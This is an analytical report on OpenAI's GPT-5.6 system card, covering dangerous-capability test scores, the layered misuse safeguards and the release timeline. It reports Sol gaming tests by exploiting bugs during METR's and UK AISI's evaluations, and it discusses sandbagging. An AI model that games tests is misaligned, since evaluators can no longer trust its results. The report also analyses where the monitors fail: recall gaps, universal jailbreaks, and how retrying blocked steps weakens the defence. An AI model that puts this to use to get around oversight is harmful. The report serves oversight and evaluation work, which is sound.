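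The remaining test has 550 tasks in which a model redesigns a stretch of DNA so that a particular protein will bind to it strongly. Other computer models score the designs, and OpenAI compares the designs with those from Ledidi, a free design program. A model has to beat Ledidi 90% of the time to reach the threshold. Sol beat Ledidi 13.7% of the time.

OpenAI chose the thresholds of 30% and 90% after surveying 20 independent experts and consulting its own experts. It set them high because experiments are slow and expensive, and errors compound from one step to the next, so it expects a model to really change what people can do only once it succeeds fairly often. Sol scored far below both thresholds. It came closer on the AAV test, where its score was almost identical to GPT-5.5's 0.528. On DNA design, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead with 13.8%. Of the three tests, Sol clearly improved on GPT-5.5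 only in protein binding, where GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%.

SecureBio's results were stronger. It tested two pre-release versions of Sol and a "railfree" variant, which apparently lacked the usual refusals. OpenAI's biological content filters were switched off for all three. According to OpenAI, one or another of these models got SecureBio's highest score to date on several expert-level tests. The best result was 53.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 68.3% on World-Class Bio, the latter about nine points above GPT-5.5. The gains were smaller on longer tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The railfree variant scored 85% on rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. It also set a record on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, where it reliably found a method that was already known and inconvenient in practice.

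SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it found important limits in the model's judgement and handling of risk. This finding doesn't fit either threshold well, because High concerns novices and Critical concerns experts making new threats, while the experts SecureBio described lack one particular skill. The finding is still a good reason for strong safeguards, and OpenAI does plan for the danger of a model helping experts with known threats.

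### Capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench

OpenAI used two cybersecurity tests that had a threshold for a High rating. One was a new set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to retrieve hidden text using a Linux computer with common hacking tools. It replaced an older set that models had mostly solved. OpenAI picked public challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. They cover attacks on websites and running programs, reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code), cryptography, and other problems.

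Sol solved 96.7% of the challenges, which leaves hardly any room for a better model to score higher. OpenAI reported 91.8% for Terra, 88.1% for GPT-5.5 and 85.2% for Luna, which still beat GPT-5.4. All three GPT-5.6 models passed OpenAI's threshold for High. Luna's result is impressive because OpenAI chose mostly challenges that a model rated High five months earlier had failed to solve. The challenges are public, so some of the improvement might come from published solutions in the training data.

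The other test was CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in real web applications that OpenAI also used for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges, omitting the rest because of technical problems. The model gets a general description of its task but no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI's security staff consider these flaws fairly straightforward. The test measures how consistently a model succeeds on a single attempt, averaged over three runs, because an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier generations.

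The July results do not include the cyber range, which had provided the main evidence for rating GPT-5.3-Codex High. OpenAI did not publish range results for GPT-5.6 until August.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Finding a flaw in a program is usually the easier part of an attack. Many flaws only make the program crash. To take control, an attacker has to use the flaw to gain smaller abilities, which security researchers call exploit primitives, such as reading or changing a chosen part of the computer's memory. The attacker then combines these until the program runs the attacker's own code. OpenAI included three tests of this work to compare the GPT-5.6 models with one another, and set no threshold for any of the tests.

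ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. It can earn up to 16 points for each flaw, starting with reaching the faulty code and ending with running code of its choice. It makes five attempts, and a point earned in any of them counts. Because partial progress raises the score, the test is useful for comparing models that rarely finish an attack. In OpenAI's table, Sol scored 73.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 47.9%, and Mythos 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 78%. The commentator thezvi had reached a similar view from the June card, writing in *GPT-5.6* that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos.

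ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI says researchers at UC Berkeley developed it with OpenAI and other AI companies. It has 869 flaws: 502 in ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must build an attack that retrieves a secret it isn't authorised to see. It gets no credit for partial progress, and another AI model checks that the attack used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the flaws within two hours and 33.7% within six. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15.1% within two hours.

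On SEC-Bench Pro, the model has to find the flaw itself. The test covers 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox. The model gets an old version of the code and a broad hint about the type of flaw. It must produce an input that triggers the flaw and causes the expected failure in that version. The testers also run the input on patched and current versions to rule out unrelated crashes. Sol solved 71.2% of the tasks on a single attempt, while GPT-5.5 solved 45.8%.

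### VulnLMP and the Critical level in cybersecurity

OpenAI's main evidence on Critical capability came from VulnLMP, an internal test on real, widely used software, including web browsers. The model gets the source code and a system that can pursue many lines of investigation for days. It must decide where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading crashes and try to turn a genuine flaw into an exploit. OpenAI treats a crash only as a lead. A reproducible attack is stronger evidence if a separate checker confirms its effect.

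OpenAI ran this test on Sol. The model found credible memory flaws in well-defended programs and in some cases turned them into exploit primitives. Sol gained a controlled primitive from one flaw that GPT-5.5 could use only to crash a program. It never produced a complete, working exploit, even though the runs included supervision and redirection. OpenAI thought Sol searched widely enough but was poor at deciding which leads deserved more effort and how to develop them.

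OpenAI counted this as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one. That seems reasonable, since Critical requires a model to build working exploits for many hardened systems without human help, and Sol could not finish one. But the public evidence is limited. OpenAI did not give the number of programs, the length of the runs or the computing power used. It also restricted its claim about critical-severity exploits to "standard configurations" without explaining what other configurations might be.

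### Results from Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

Two outside organisations tested Sol's cyber skills before release, and OpenAI summarised their findings. One of them, Irregular, judged Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. On Irregular's new FrontierCyber test, which involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current commercial software and hardware, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

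Sol found some serious flaws on FrontierCyber. One let users with read-only access change and delete data in a widely used database system, and another let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system. Finding zero-days in software that people rely on is uncomfortably close to the wording of the Critical threshold. But the threshold also requires working exploits at all levels of severity in many hardened systems, and Sol fell well short of that, with a success rate of about 10% and no successes in the hardest category. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws.

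Sol solved seven of the 11 long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February. Sol's average success rate was 28%, about three points higher than GPT-5.5's. Like GPT-5.5, Sol also solved all 22 medium and hard tasks in a set of narrower challenges. It averaged over 90% on attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but only 56% on evading detection. Irregular still saw limits in Sol's ability to deal with hardened targets, coordinate an attack and conceal its activity.

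The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a larger improvement. One of its exercises, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Sol completed it in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two. With so few attempts, some of the gap could be luck. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. Sol also scored higher on the institute's expert capture-the-flag tasks, with 95% to GPT-5.5's 85%, but the margins of error overlap.

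Sol did not finish the institute's other network, Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine and old communication methods switched off. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. UK AISI concluded that Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it is inside and someone has told it to attack. The institute noted that its test networks are much smaller and simpler than real ones. Its finding supports a High rating, though there is some doubt about whether a network without active defenders is a "reasonably hardened" target.

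### Self-improvement, where all three stayed below High

OpenAI revised its tests of AI research ability for this launch because models had nearly mastered one old test and another contained unsolvable problems. The new set includes 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Sol fixed 68.3% of them, Terra 67.8% and Luna 50.8%, according to OpenAI. Other tests include writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, entering data-science competitions, and training or improving small language models.

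On NanoGPT, a model has to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model to a set standard. The score is the share of the original time that it saves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Terra saved 14.5% and Sol 9.7%, while the best human solution saves 72.4%. Terra also scored slightly higher on PostTrainBench Lite, which gives a model five hours to improve an open-source language model, with 51.5% to Sol's 50.3%. OpenAI noted that the models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies on that test, and that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model can run training at frontier scale. OpenAI gave no numerical threshold for a High rating in this category.

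METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete alone, also tested Sol. It detected so much cheating by Sol, such as exploiting bugs in the tests, that it did not consider its usual measurement reliable. Based on other results and incident reports that OpenAI shared, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement concerns the Critical threshold, which is higher than the High threshold.

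### Which results OpenAI published for each model

"Chart" means OpenAI plotted a result without giving the figure in its text, and a dash means OpenAI reported no result for that model. Outside testers tested only Sol.

| Test | Used for | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High, biology | 55.5% | Above 31% | Above 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High, biology | 43.5% | Below 54% | Below 54% |
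| Tacit knowledge, refusals counted as correct | High, biology | Chart | 84.1% | Chart |
| TroubleshootingBench | High, biology | 48.0% | Chart | Chart |
| AAV shells | Critical, biology | 0.529 | – | – |
| Protein binding | Critical, biology | 7.6% | – | – |
| DNA design | Critical, biology | 13.7% | – | – |
| SecureBio's tests | Outside evidence, biology | Reported | – | – |
| Capture-the-flag | High, cybersecurity | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% |
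| CVE-Bench | High, cybersecurity | Chart | Chart | Chart |
| VulnLMP | Critical, cybersecurity | No full exploit | – | – |
| ExploitBench | Comparison | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% |
| ExploitGym | Comparison | 33.7% (six hours) | 23.2% | 12.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Comparison | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% |
| Irregular's and UK AISI's tests | Outside evidence, cybersecurity | Reported | – | – |
| Research debugging | Self-improvement | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% |
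| KernelGen (low-level code) | Self-improvement | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% |
| NanoGPT | Self-improvement | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Self-improvement | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% |
| METR's tests | Outside evidence, self-improvement | Reported | – | – |

The three models share a rating, but their scores on the harder cyber tests are far apart. Sol scored more than twice as high as Luna on ExploitBench. The ExploitGym comparison is less certain because OpenAI's table omits the time limit for Terra and Luna, and Sol scored much higher with six hours.

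### Whether Terra and Luna reached High on their own results

OpenAI wrote that in cybersecurity Terra and Luna are less capable overall than Sol but "do reach our High threshold", so it did not rate them High simply because Sol was. Terra's rating is well supported, because it beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already rated High, on capture-the-flag, ExploitBench and SEC-Bench Pro.

Luna is closer to the threshold for a High rating. It did better than GPT-5.4 on capture-the-flag challenges, and GPT-5.4 was rated High, so consistency with earlier ratings favours rating Luna High. Luna narrowly beat GPT-5.5 on SEC-Bench Pro but scored almost 15 points lower than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. It seems fairly good at finding flaws and much weaker at turning them into attacks.

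The August version of Luna raises more doubt. It passed the capture-the-flag threshold, but OpenAI reported that it fell below the High threshold on CVE-Bench. It also solved only eight of 13 scenarios on the cyber range, two fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, while the August version of Sol solved ten of 12. The scenarios Luna failed included ones that involved evading detection software and getting past a firewall.

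OpenAI would probably not have rated this version of Luna High under the standard it applied in February. At that time, it required a model to pass a test for each of three skills, and it rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model lacked consistency, which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench. In August, OpenAI rated Luna High even though Luna failed the same test, and it did not explain why the failure mattered less than it had in February. It may have chosen the rating as a precaution, or because the safeguards for Luna already existed. The August results come from a later version and do not show that the July version failed CVE-Bench, but they suggest that OpenAI had loosened its requirements for a High rating since February.

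If Luna is really below High, rating it High is not very dangerous, because the result is some unnecessary restrictions for users. Wrongly ruling out Critical would be much worse, because OpenAI would be developing and selling a model without the protections it considers essential.

### Whether Sol's results rule out Critical for Terra and Luna

OpenAI published no results for Terra or Luna on its Critical tests. In cybersecurity, it argued that ruling out Critical for Sol also rules it out for Terra and Luna, because they are smaller and less capable on proxies such as capture-the-flag. In biology, it declared all three models below Critical based on three tests reported only for Sol, presumably by the same reasoning.

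The conclusion follows from two assumptions: that Sol's failure on the Critical tests reflects what Sol can really do, and that neither smaller model is better than Sol at anything the Critical threshold requires.

Whether the tests show what Sol can do depends on elicitation, which means using instructions, tools, time and further training to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation does little to weaken a High rating, since a model that passes under bad conditions has still passed, but it can completely undermine a conclusion that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI treats its test results only as a lower bound on what the model can do.

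GPT-5.5's scores give an idea of how large the effect can be. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95% on ExploitGym and 63.1% on SEC-Bench Pro, while OpenAI's July table has 15.1% and 45.8%. The two sets of results are about as far apart as the scores of Sol and Terra. The time limits, test version or model settings may have differed. Neowin also reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which is higher than Sol's score.

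Sol can also do better when several copies work together. Running four agents in parallel raised its SEC-Bench Pro score from 71.2% to 74.3%. OpenAI allowed for this on VulnLMP by giving Sol a lot of computing power and many parallel lines of work. Sol's main weakness there was judgement, so adding more copies might not have helped much.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not drop. That is reassuring, though answering questions is very different from carrying out a security investigation over several days. UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of samples on its cyber tests. Cheating would more often raise a model's scores than lower them, so it threatens the rule-out less than sandbagging would.

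If Sol really is the stronger model in the ways that matter, poor elicitation is less likely to have hidden a Critical capability in the smaller models than in Sol. Even if OpenAI underestimated Sol and it was really just above the Critical threshold, Luna would still be below it unless the tests missed enough ability to cover the gap between the two models as well. That gap is 40 points on ExploitBench. Terra has a smaller margin for error because its gap is only 21 points.

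The cybersecurity results support the assumption that Sol is stronger than Terra and Luna. Sol scored higher than Terra, and Terra higher than Luna, on all four cyber tests in the launch table. OpenAI cited capture-the-flag as its example, but ExploitBench would have been a better choice, because Sol is near the maximum score on capture-the-flag and that test does not measure the judgement that held Sol back on VulnLMP. On the August cyber range, Luna passed no scenario that Sol failed.

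On other tests, a smaller model has sometimes scored higher than a larger one. Terra beat Sol at speeding up the training of a language model and on the tacit-knowledge questions. A year earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved a cyber range scenario that gpt-5-thinking could not. None of these results is anywhere near Critical, but they show that a smaller model can be better at a particular task, which capture-the-flag scores would not reveal.

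The assumption has less direct support in biology. Terra and Luna have no published scores on the three design tests. On GeneBench Pro, a set of long genomics analyses unrelated to weapons, OpenAI reported scores of 28.7% for Sol, 23.3% for Terra and 10.8% for Luna, so the usual order holds in some computational biology. Sol was so far below the thresholds for protein binding and DNA design that Terra would need to do several times better than Sol to reach either. Terra could plausibly reach the threshold only on the AAV test, where it would have to beat Sol by 0.071. Under the majority rule, passing one of the three tests would not make Terra Critical.

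OpenAI was therefore probably right to rule out Critical for Terra and Luna, and it could have checked this by running VulnLMP and the three design tests on Terra. In August, OpenAI placed the new versions of Sol and Luna below Critical in cybersecurity because their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July versions. For Luna, this reasoning was even less direct than in July, because OpenAI had ruled out Critical for the July version by inference from Sol.

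## The safeguards placed on each GPT-5.6 model

OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High, so before releasing any of them it had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Sol, Terra and Luna share most of the safeguards, but Sol and Terra also have a kind of monitor that Luna lacks. In its July card, OpenAI explained this only in general terms, saying that the differences reflect what each model can do.

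### Who might misuse the models, and how

OpenAI designed the safeguards around threat models, which describe who might misuse a model, what they would try to do and what currently stops them. In biology, the main concern at the High level is a novice who wants to obtain or make a known agent and use it. OpenAI also plans for experts who want help creating or modifying known threats, and expects them to keep probing the model with dual-use questions, which can serve ordinary research or weapons work.

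OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting tailored to their situation, so frequent refusals or a ban would slow them down considerably. It is therefore less worried about one dangerous answer getting through. To test the safeguards, it worked with outside experts to map the stages by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and it wrote less detailed scenarios for other kinds of pathogen.

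In cybersecurity, OpenAI prioritizes three kinds of disaster: a break-in to the systems that control industrial equipment, a self-spreading attack through widely used software, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banking systems. It believes mid-tier states, criminal groups and cyberterrorists currently lack the skills, staff, hardware or money to carry these out without getting caught. It described the progress of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as "broad but shallow". The models can research vulnerabilities for long stretches, perhaps at scale against weakly defended targets, but this doesn't necessarily remove the obstacles to attacking well-defended ones. OpenAI therefore also designed the safeguards to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking large numbers of weak targets indiscriminately.

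According to OpenAI, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every turn would get worse results with much more effort. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many different prohibited requests.

### What happens to a harmful request

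OpenAI trained all three models to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. In cybersecurity, the models may teach, debug code and help look for flaws in a program. They should refuse to help spread advanced malware, or to carry out long autonomous searches for flaws and multi-step attacks on other people's live systems. In biology, the refusal training covers high-risk steps on known routes to weapons and dual-use research on dangerous agents.

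A jailbreak may get past this training, so OpenAI also runs automated monitors on every conversation. Fast topic classifiers check whether the content concerns one of the two High areas. If it does, a slower model, the safety reasoner, checks whether the answer matches an entry on OpenAI's list of threats and, if the risk is high, blocks it before the user sees it. The reasoner examines only flagged conversations, which saves computing power but means it can't catch a harmful conversation that the classifiers miss.

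The monitors are stricter than the refusal training. They block some dual-use help that the model would otherwise give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or developing a chain of exploits. OpenAI relaxes some of these blocks for vetted users in its trusted access programmes, but still monitors those users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

If an account is flagged often or seriously enough, OpenAI may review it more closely, usually with automated tools and sometimes with human reviewers. It looks for patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits. It can then increase monitoring of the account, apply stricter blocking, restrict its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ban it. Businesses that build on the API can attach an identifier to each of their users' requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person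 without cutting off the whole business. Without identifiers, OpenAI presumably finds it harder to tell that a series of requests came from the same person.

OpenAI wrote in its June announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that no single safeguard was enough against a determined attacker. It expects its layers of safeguards to make up for one another's failures. It trains the models' biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the same prompt is less likely to defeat both.

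### Activation classifiers, which Luna lacks

As a language model writes, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. OpenAI trained new classifiers to recognise patterns in these numbers that suggest the model may be about to produce harmful content. When a classifier detects one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases.

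An activation classifier could catch a request whose wording looks harmless, because it uses the model's internal processing as well as the visible text. But the patterns in that processing differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune a separate classifier for each one, as it did for Sol and Terra.

Sol, Terra and Luna all have an updated version of the topic classifiers from GPT-5.5. Sol and Terra also have topic classifiers that use activations. A flag from either kind sends the conversation to the safety reasoner. Because Luna lacks the second kind, a harmful conversation with it has one fewer chance of reaching the reasoner.

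| Layer | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation classifiers that can pause an answer | Higher-risk cases | Higher-risk cases | No |
| Topic classifiers that use activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Updated topic classifiers from GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety reasoner and blocking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted access for vetted users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
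| Security for the model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's reason for the difference is more convincing in cybersecurity than in biology. Luna did much worse than Sol at turning software flaws into attacks, so a jailbroken Luna would be less useful to an attacker. The published biology results show no comparable gap on the tests OpenAI used for the High rating. The August version of Luna scored higher than the August version of Sol on tacit laboratory knowledge.

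Luna's price also weakens the case for giving it fewer safeguard layers. It costs a fifth as much to use as Sol, which makes it attractive to the attackers with few resources that OpenAI wants to stop. Someone attacking thousands of weak targets might do better with a cheaper model, even if it succeeds less often.

### How well the models refuse on their own

OpenAI tested the refusal training without the monitors. The biology prompts came from red-teaming, real use and synthetic data that OpenAI had kept out of training. The scores below are the share of safe answers, except in the row on harmless prompts, which gives the share of prompts that the model did not refuse. OpenAI did not label the cybersecurity measure, but it is presumably also the share of safe answers.

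| Prompts | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe risk | 95.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Biology, dual-use | 92.6% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Biology, harmless | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Cybersecurity, from real use | 92.8% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic | 97.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

By this measure, Luna, the cheapest model, refuses harmful requests about as well as Sol. In biology, all three models were slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 on the severe prompts, a small regression that OpenAI acknowledged, but they refused far fewer harmless requests. In cybersecurity, all three improved on GPT-5.5.

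Sol still gave an unsafe answer to about one in 18 of the severe biology prompts, so the safeguards depend heavily on the monitors. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in each set, so it is unclear whether the differences of a point or less between the tiers are meaningful.

Sol and Luna were further apart in August, when OpenAI released new versions of both in ChatGPT with the July safeguards. On cybersecurity prompts from real use, Sol's score rose to 99.9% and Luna's fell to 97.4%, which means Sol gave one unsafe answer per thousand prompts and Luna gave 26. On the synthetic prompts, Luna scored higher, with 99.7% to Sol's 98.2%.

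### How much the monitors catch

OpenAI measured the monitors' recall, the share of harmful cases they flag. The figures cover the whole system, from topic classifier to safety reasoner.

| Recall | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |

The test set is deliberately hard. It includes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the monitors to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI hadn't seen in real use. The monitors would probably catch a larger share of ordinary misuse. But a skilled attacker would look for the cases they miss, so the monitors could perform worse in practice than the figures show.

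OpenAI did not explain how the overall figure relates to the other two. Presumably, a case counts as caught overall if the monitors flag either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks failed independently in cybersecurity, they would both miss only about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202), and overall recall would be about 95%, but the reported figure is 80.6%. On this reading, and if all three figures come from the same cases, the prompt check misses about 96% of the cybersecurity cases that the answer check misses, compared with about half in biology. The prompt check therefore adds very little protection in cybersecurity, at least on this test.

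The biology figures were the same in the June preview and the July release, and the cybersecurity figures changed only slightly. In June, OpenAI reported a cybersecurity recall of 71.6% on prompts, 81.0% on generated answers and 81.6% overall. By July, recall on this test set had risen by about three points on prompts but fallen by about one point both on generated answers and overall, even though OpenAI had fixed weaknesses that testers found during those weeks.

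OpenAI also said that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It found that the safety reasoner performed about as well as it had with GPT-5.5, so most of the increase probably comes from stricter rules and the new classifiers. The increase doesn't show that the safeguards catch a larger share of real attacks, since some of the blocked activity is legitimate work. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate with the recall figures.

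OpenAI does not break down the recall figures by model. This is a serious omission for Luna, which lacks the activation classifiers. If OpenAI measured the system as it runs on Sol, the figures may overstate how much the system catches on Luna.

OpenAI has also begun testing the biology safeguards against Critical capability. It wrote four scenarios involving novel threats and used them to develop six proxy tasks. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting these tasks. OpenAI does not publish the scenarios because they might help someone cause harm.

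### Attempts to break the safeguards

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which a model may need hundreds of tool calls. The tests showed whether a jailbreak kept working throughout a long task and whether it made the model perform worse.

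With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, which is still a lot for someone who can choose among many targets. The rate fell to 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

The 0% applies to this one attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the fixes. It shows that OpenAI can close a weakness it has found, but it is much weaker evidence of protection against attacks nobody has found yet. OpenAI published no such result for Terra or Luna, and none for biology.

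Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They could see the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. Real attackers would not have this information, so the test was harder on the safeguards than ordinary use. OpenAI said it had dealt with everything these organisations found before the July launch.

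UK AISI, which had similar access, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing and expected further testing to find more. OpenAI said it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks, a weaker claim than it made about the private testers' findings. UK AISI had also got past the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 and could not verify the final fix, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The public account of the GPT-5.6 tests comes from OpenAI. UK AISI's blog listed no post about GPT-5.6's safeguards up to 26 October 2026.

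### Ten harmful steps in a row

OpenAI's threat models rely heavily on someone misusing a model needing many harmful answers. Even imperfect monitors should stop such a person, because each answer is another chance to catch them. How much this helps depends on whether missing one answer makes a monitor more likely to miss the next.

Suppose an attacker needs ten harmful answers from a model and the monitors flag 79.8% of harmful cybersecurity answers, as they did in OpenAI's test. They miss the other 20.2%. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that all ten answers get through is

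$$0.202^{10} \approx 0.00000011,$$

or about one in nine million. A real cyberattack may need dozens or hundreds of turns, which would make success even less likely.

Now suppose one weakness in the monitors causes every miss. An attacker who has found it can get all ten answers as easily as one. If the attacker has a 20.2% chance of having found the weakness, the chance of getting all ten answers is also 20.2%, so needing ten answers rather than one adds almost no protection.

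The calculation assumes that attempts succeed independently, but a universal jailbreak works repeatedly. Although most cases probably lie between these extremes, even a small chance of a shared weakness dominates the probability of repeated success. If one attacker in a hundred has a jailbreak that always works, a randomly chosen attacker has at least a one in a hundred chance of succeeding ten times, even if the probability calculated under independence is much lower. UK AISI's results suggest that such jailbreaks exist for a sufficiently skilled team with good access.

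The calculation also assumes that a single block ends the attempt. If misses are independent but the attacker can retry each blocked step, ten successes take about 50 tries on average, and the monitors would block about 40 of them. OpenAI wrote that an attacker's effort rises "exponentially" when every turn needs its own jailbreak. That is true if a block sends the attacker back to the beginning, but if the attacker can retry from the blocked step, the effort rises only in proportion to the number of steps.

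OpenAI's argument therefore depends on account enforcement. Forty blocked requests should draw attention to an account, and a ban could force the attacker to start again. OpenAI published no figures on how many flags lead to a ban, how long it takes, or how easily a banned person can return with a new account.

### Whether the evidence is sufficient for each tier

OpenAI sets no number for "sufficiently minimize", so outsiders have no standard for judging these results. When OpenAI announced version 2 of the framework, it promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on that version, approved of the general approach to misuse safeguards but called the High standard "super vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

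The public evidence for the biology safeguards is reasonably good. Each model gives safe answers to about 95% of the severe prompts, the monitors catch about 95% of a hard test set, and OpenAI deliberately trained the two layers separately. A novice who needs repeated help would probably trigger several flags. The evidence is weakest on universal jailbreaks for biology, because private testers looked for them but no result has been published. The case is slightly stronger for Sol and Terra than for Luna because of their activation classifiers.

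The evidence is weaker for Sol in cybersecurity. Sol has every layer of safeguards, but it is also the most capable of the three models, and UK AISI repeatedly found ways to bypass them. The public results suggest that the safeguards make misuse harder and easier to detect, but not that they can withstand a skilled attacker. OpenAI may consider this sufficient because Sol could not complete attacks on hardened targets and because OpenAI expects the model to benefit defenders more than attackers. Both reasons could become less convincing as models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

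Terra has the same safeguard layers as Sol and is less capable in cybersecurity, so its remaining risk is probably lower. But OpenAI trained Terra's activation classifiers separately and has not published evidence showing whether they work as well as Sol's. The case for Luna's safety depends mainly on its limited ability to carry out attacks. That may well be enough, since it is doubtful that Luna is above the High threshold in cybersecurity, but the public evidence on its safeguards is little more than refusal scores.

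The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation drew on an internal Safeguards Report, and the card contains only a public summary of it. OpenAI withheld some details because they could help attackers, which is reasonable for a list of the cases that its monitors miss. But when version 2 of the framework came out, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI planned to publish its safeguards reports with each new model. OpenAI has not published the report's estimate of the remaining risk for any of the three GPT-5.6 models. It could probably release the recall figures for each tier, and the results of retesting after UK AISI's findings, without giving attackers much help.

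## What the rating changed in release dates and access, June to August 2026

Under its framework, OpenAI cannot release a model rated High to the public until the model's safeguards are in place. The rating therefore affected when people got GPT-5.6, and it still affects what they can do with it. The US government also influenced the release dates, for its own reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
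| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on early government access to advanced AI models |
| 3 June | Four private red-teaming organisations begin testing GPT-5.6's safeguards |
| 25 June | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens a limited preview of Sol, Terra and Luna |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces the date of the general release |
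| 9 July | General release begins in ChatGPT, Codex and the API |
| 6 August | OpenAI releases new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT |

### The safeguards and the government's request

The private red-teamers were still looking for jailbreaks when the preview opened. Their testing helped OpenAI meet the framework's requirement for evidence that a High model's safeguards work.

OpenAI wrote in June that it was starting the limited preview with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It also gave two other reasons for "a phased release": the jump in capability, and the uncertainty left by tests that cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI might therefore have released GPT-5.6 in stages even if the government had not asked.

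Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have wanted to move faster. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo to staff, first reported by The Information, in which he called the limited rollout "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a "couple of weeks later", and the wider release came after 13 days. The government's request probably explains most of that wait. The framework explains at least part of the 23 days between the start of red-teaming and the preview. OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released the model, so we can't measure either effect more exactly.

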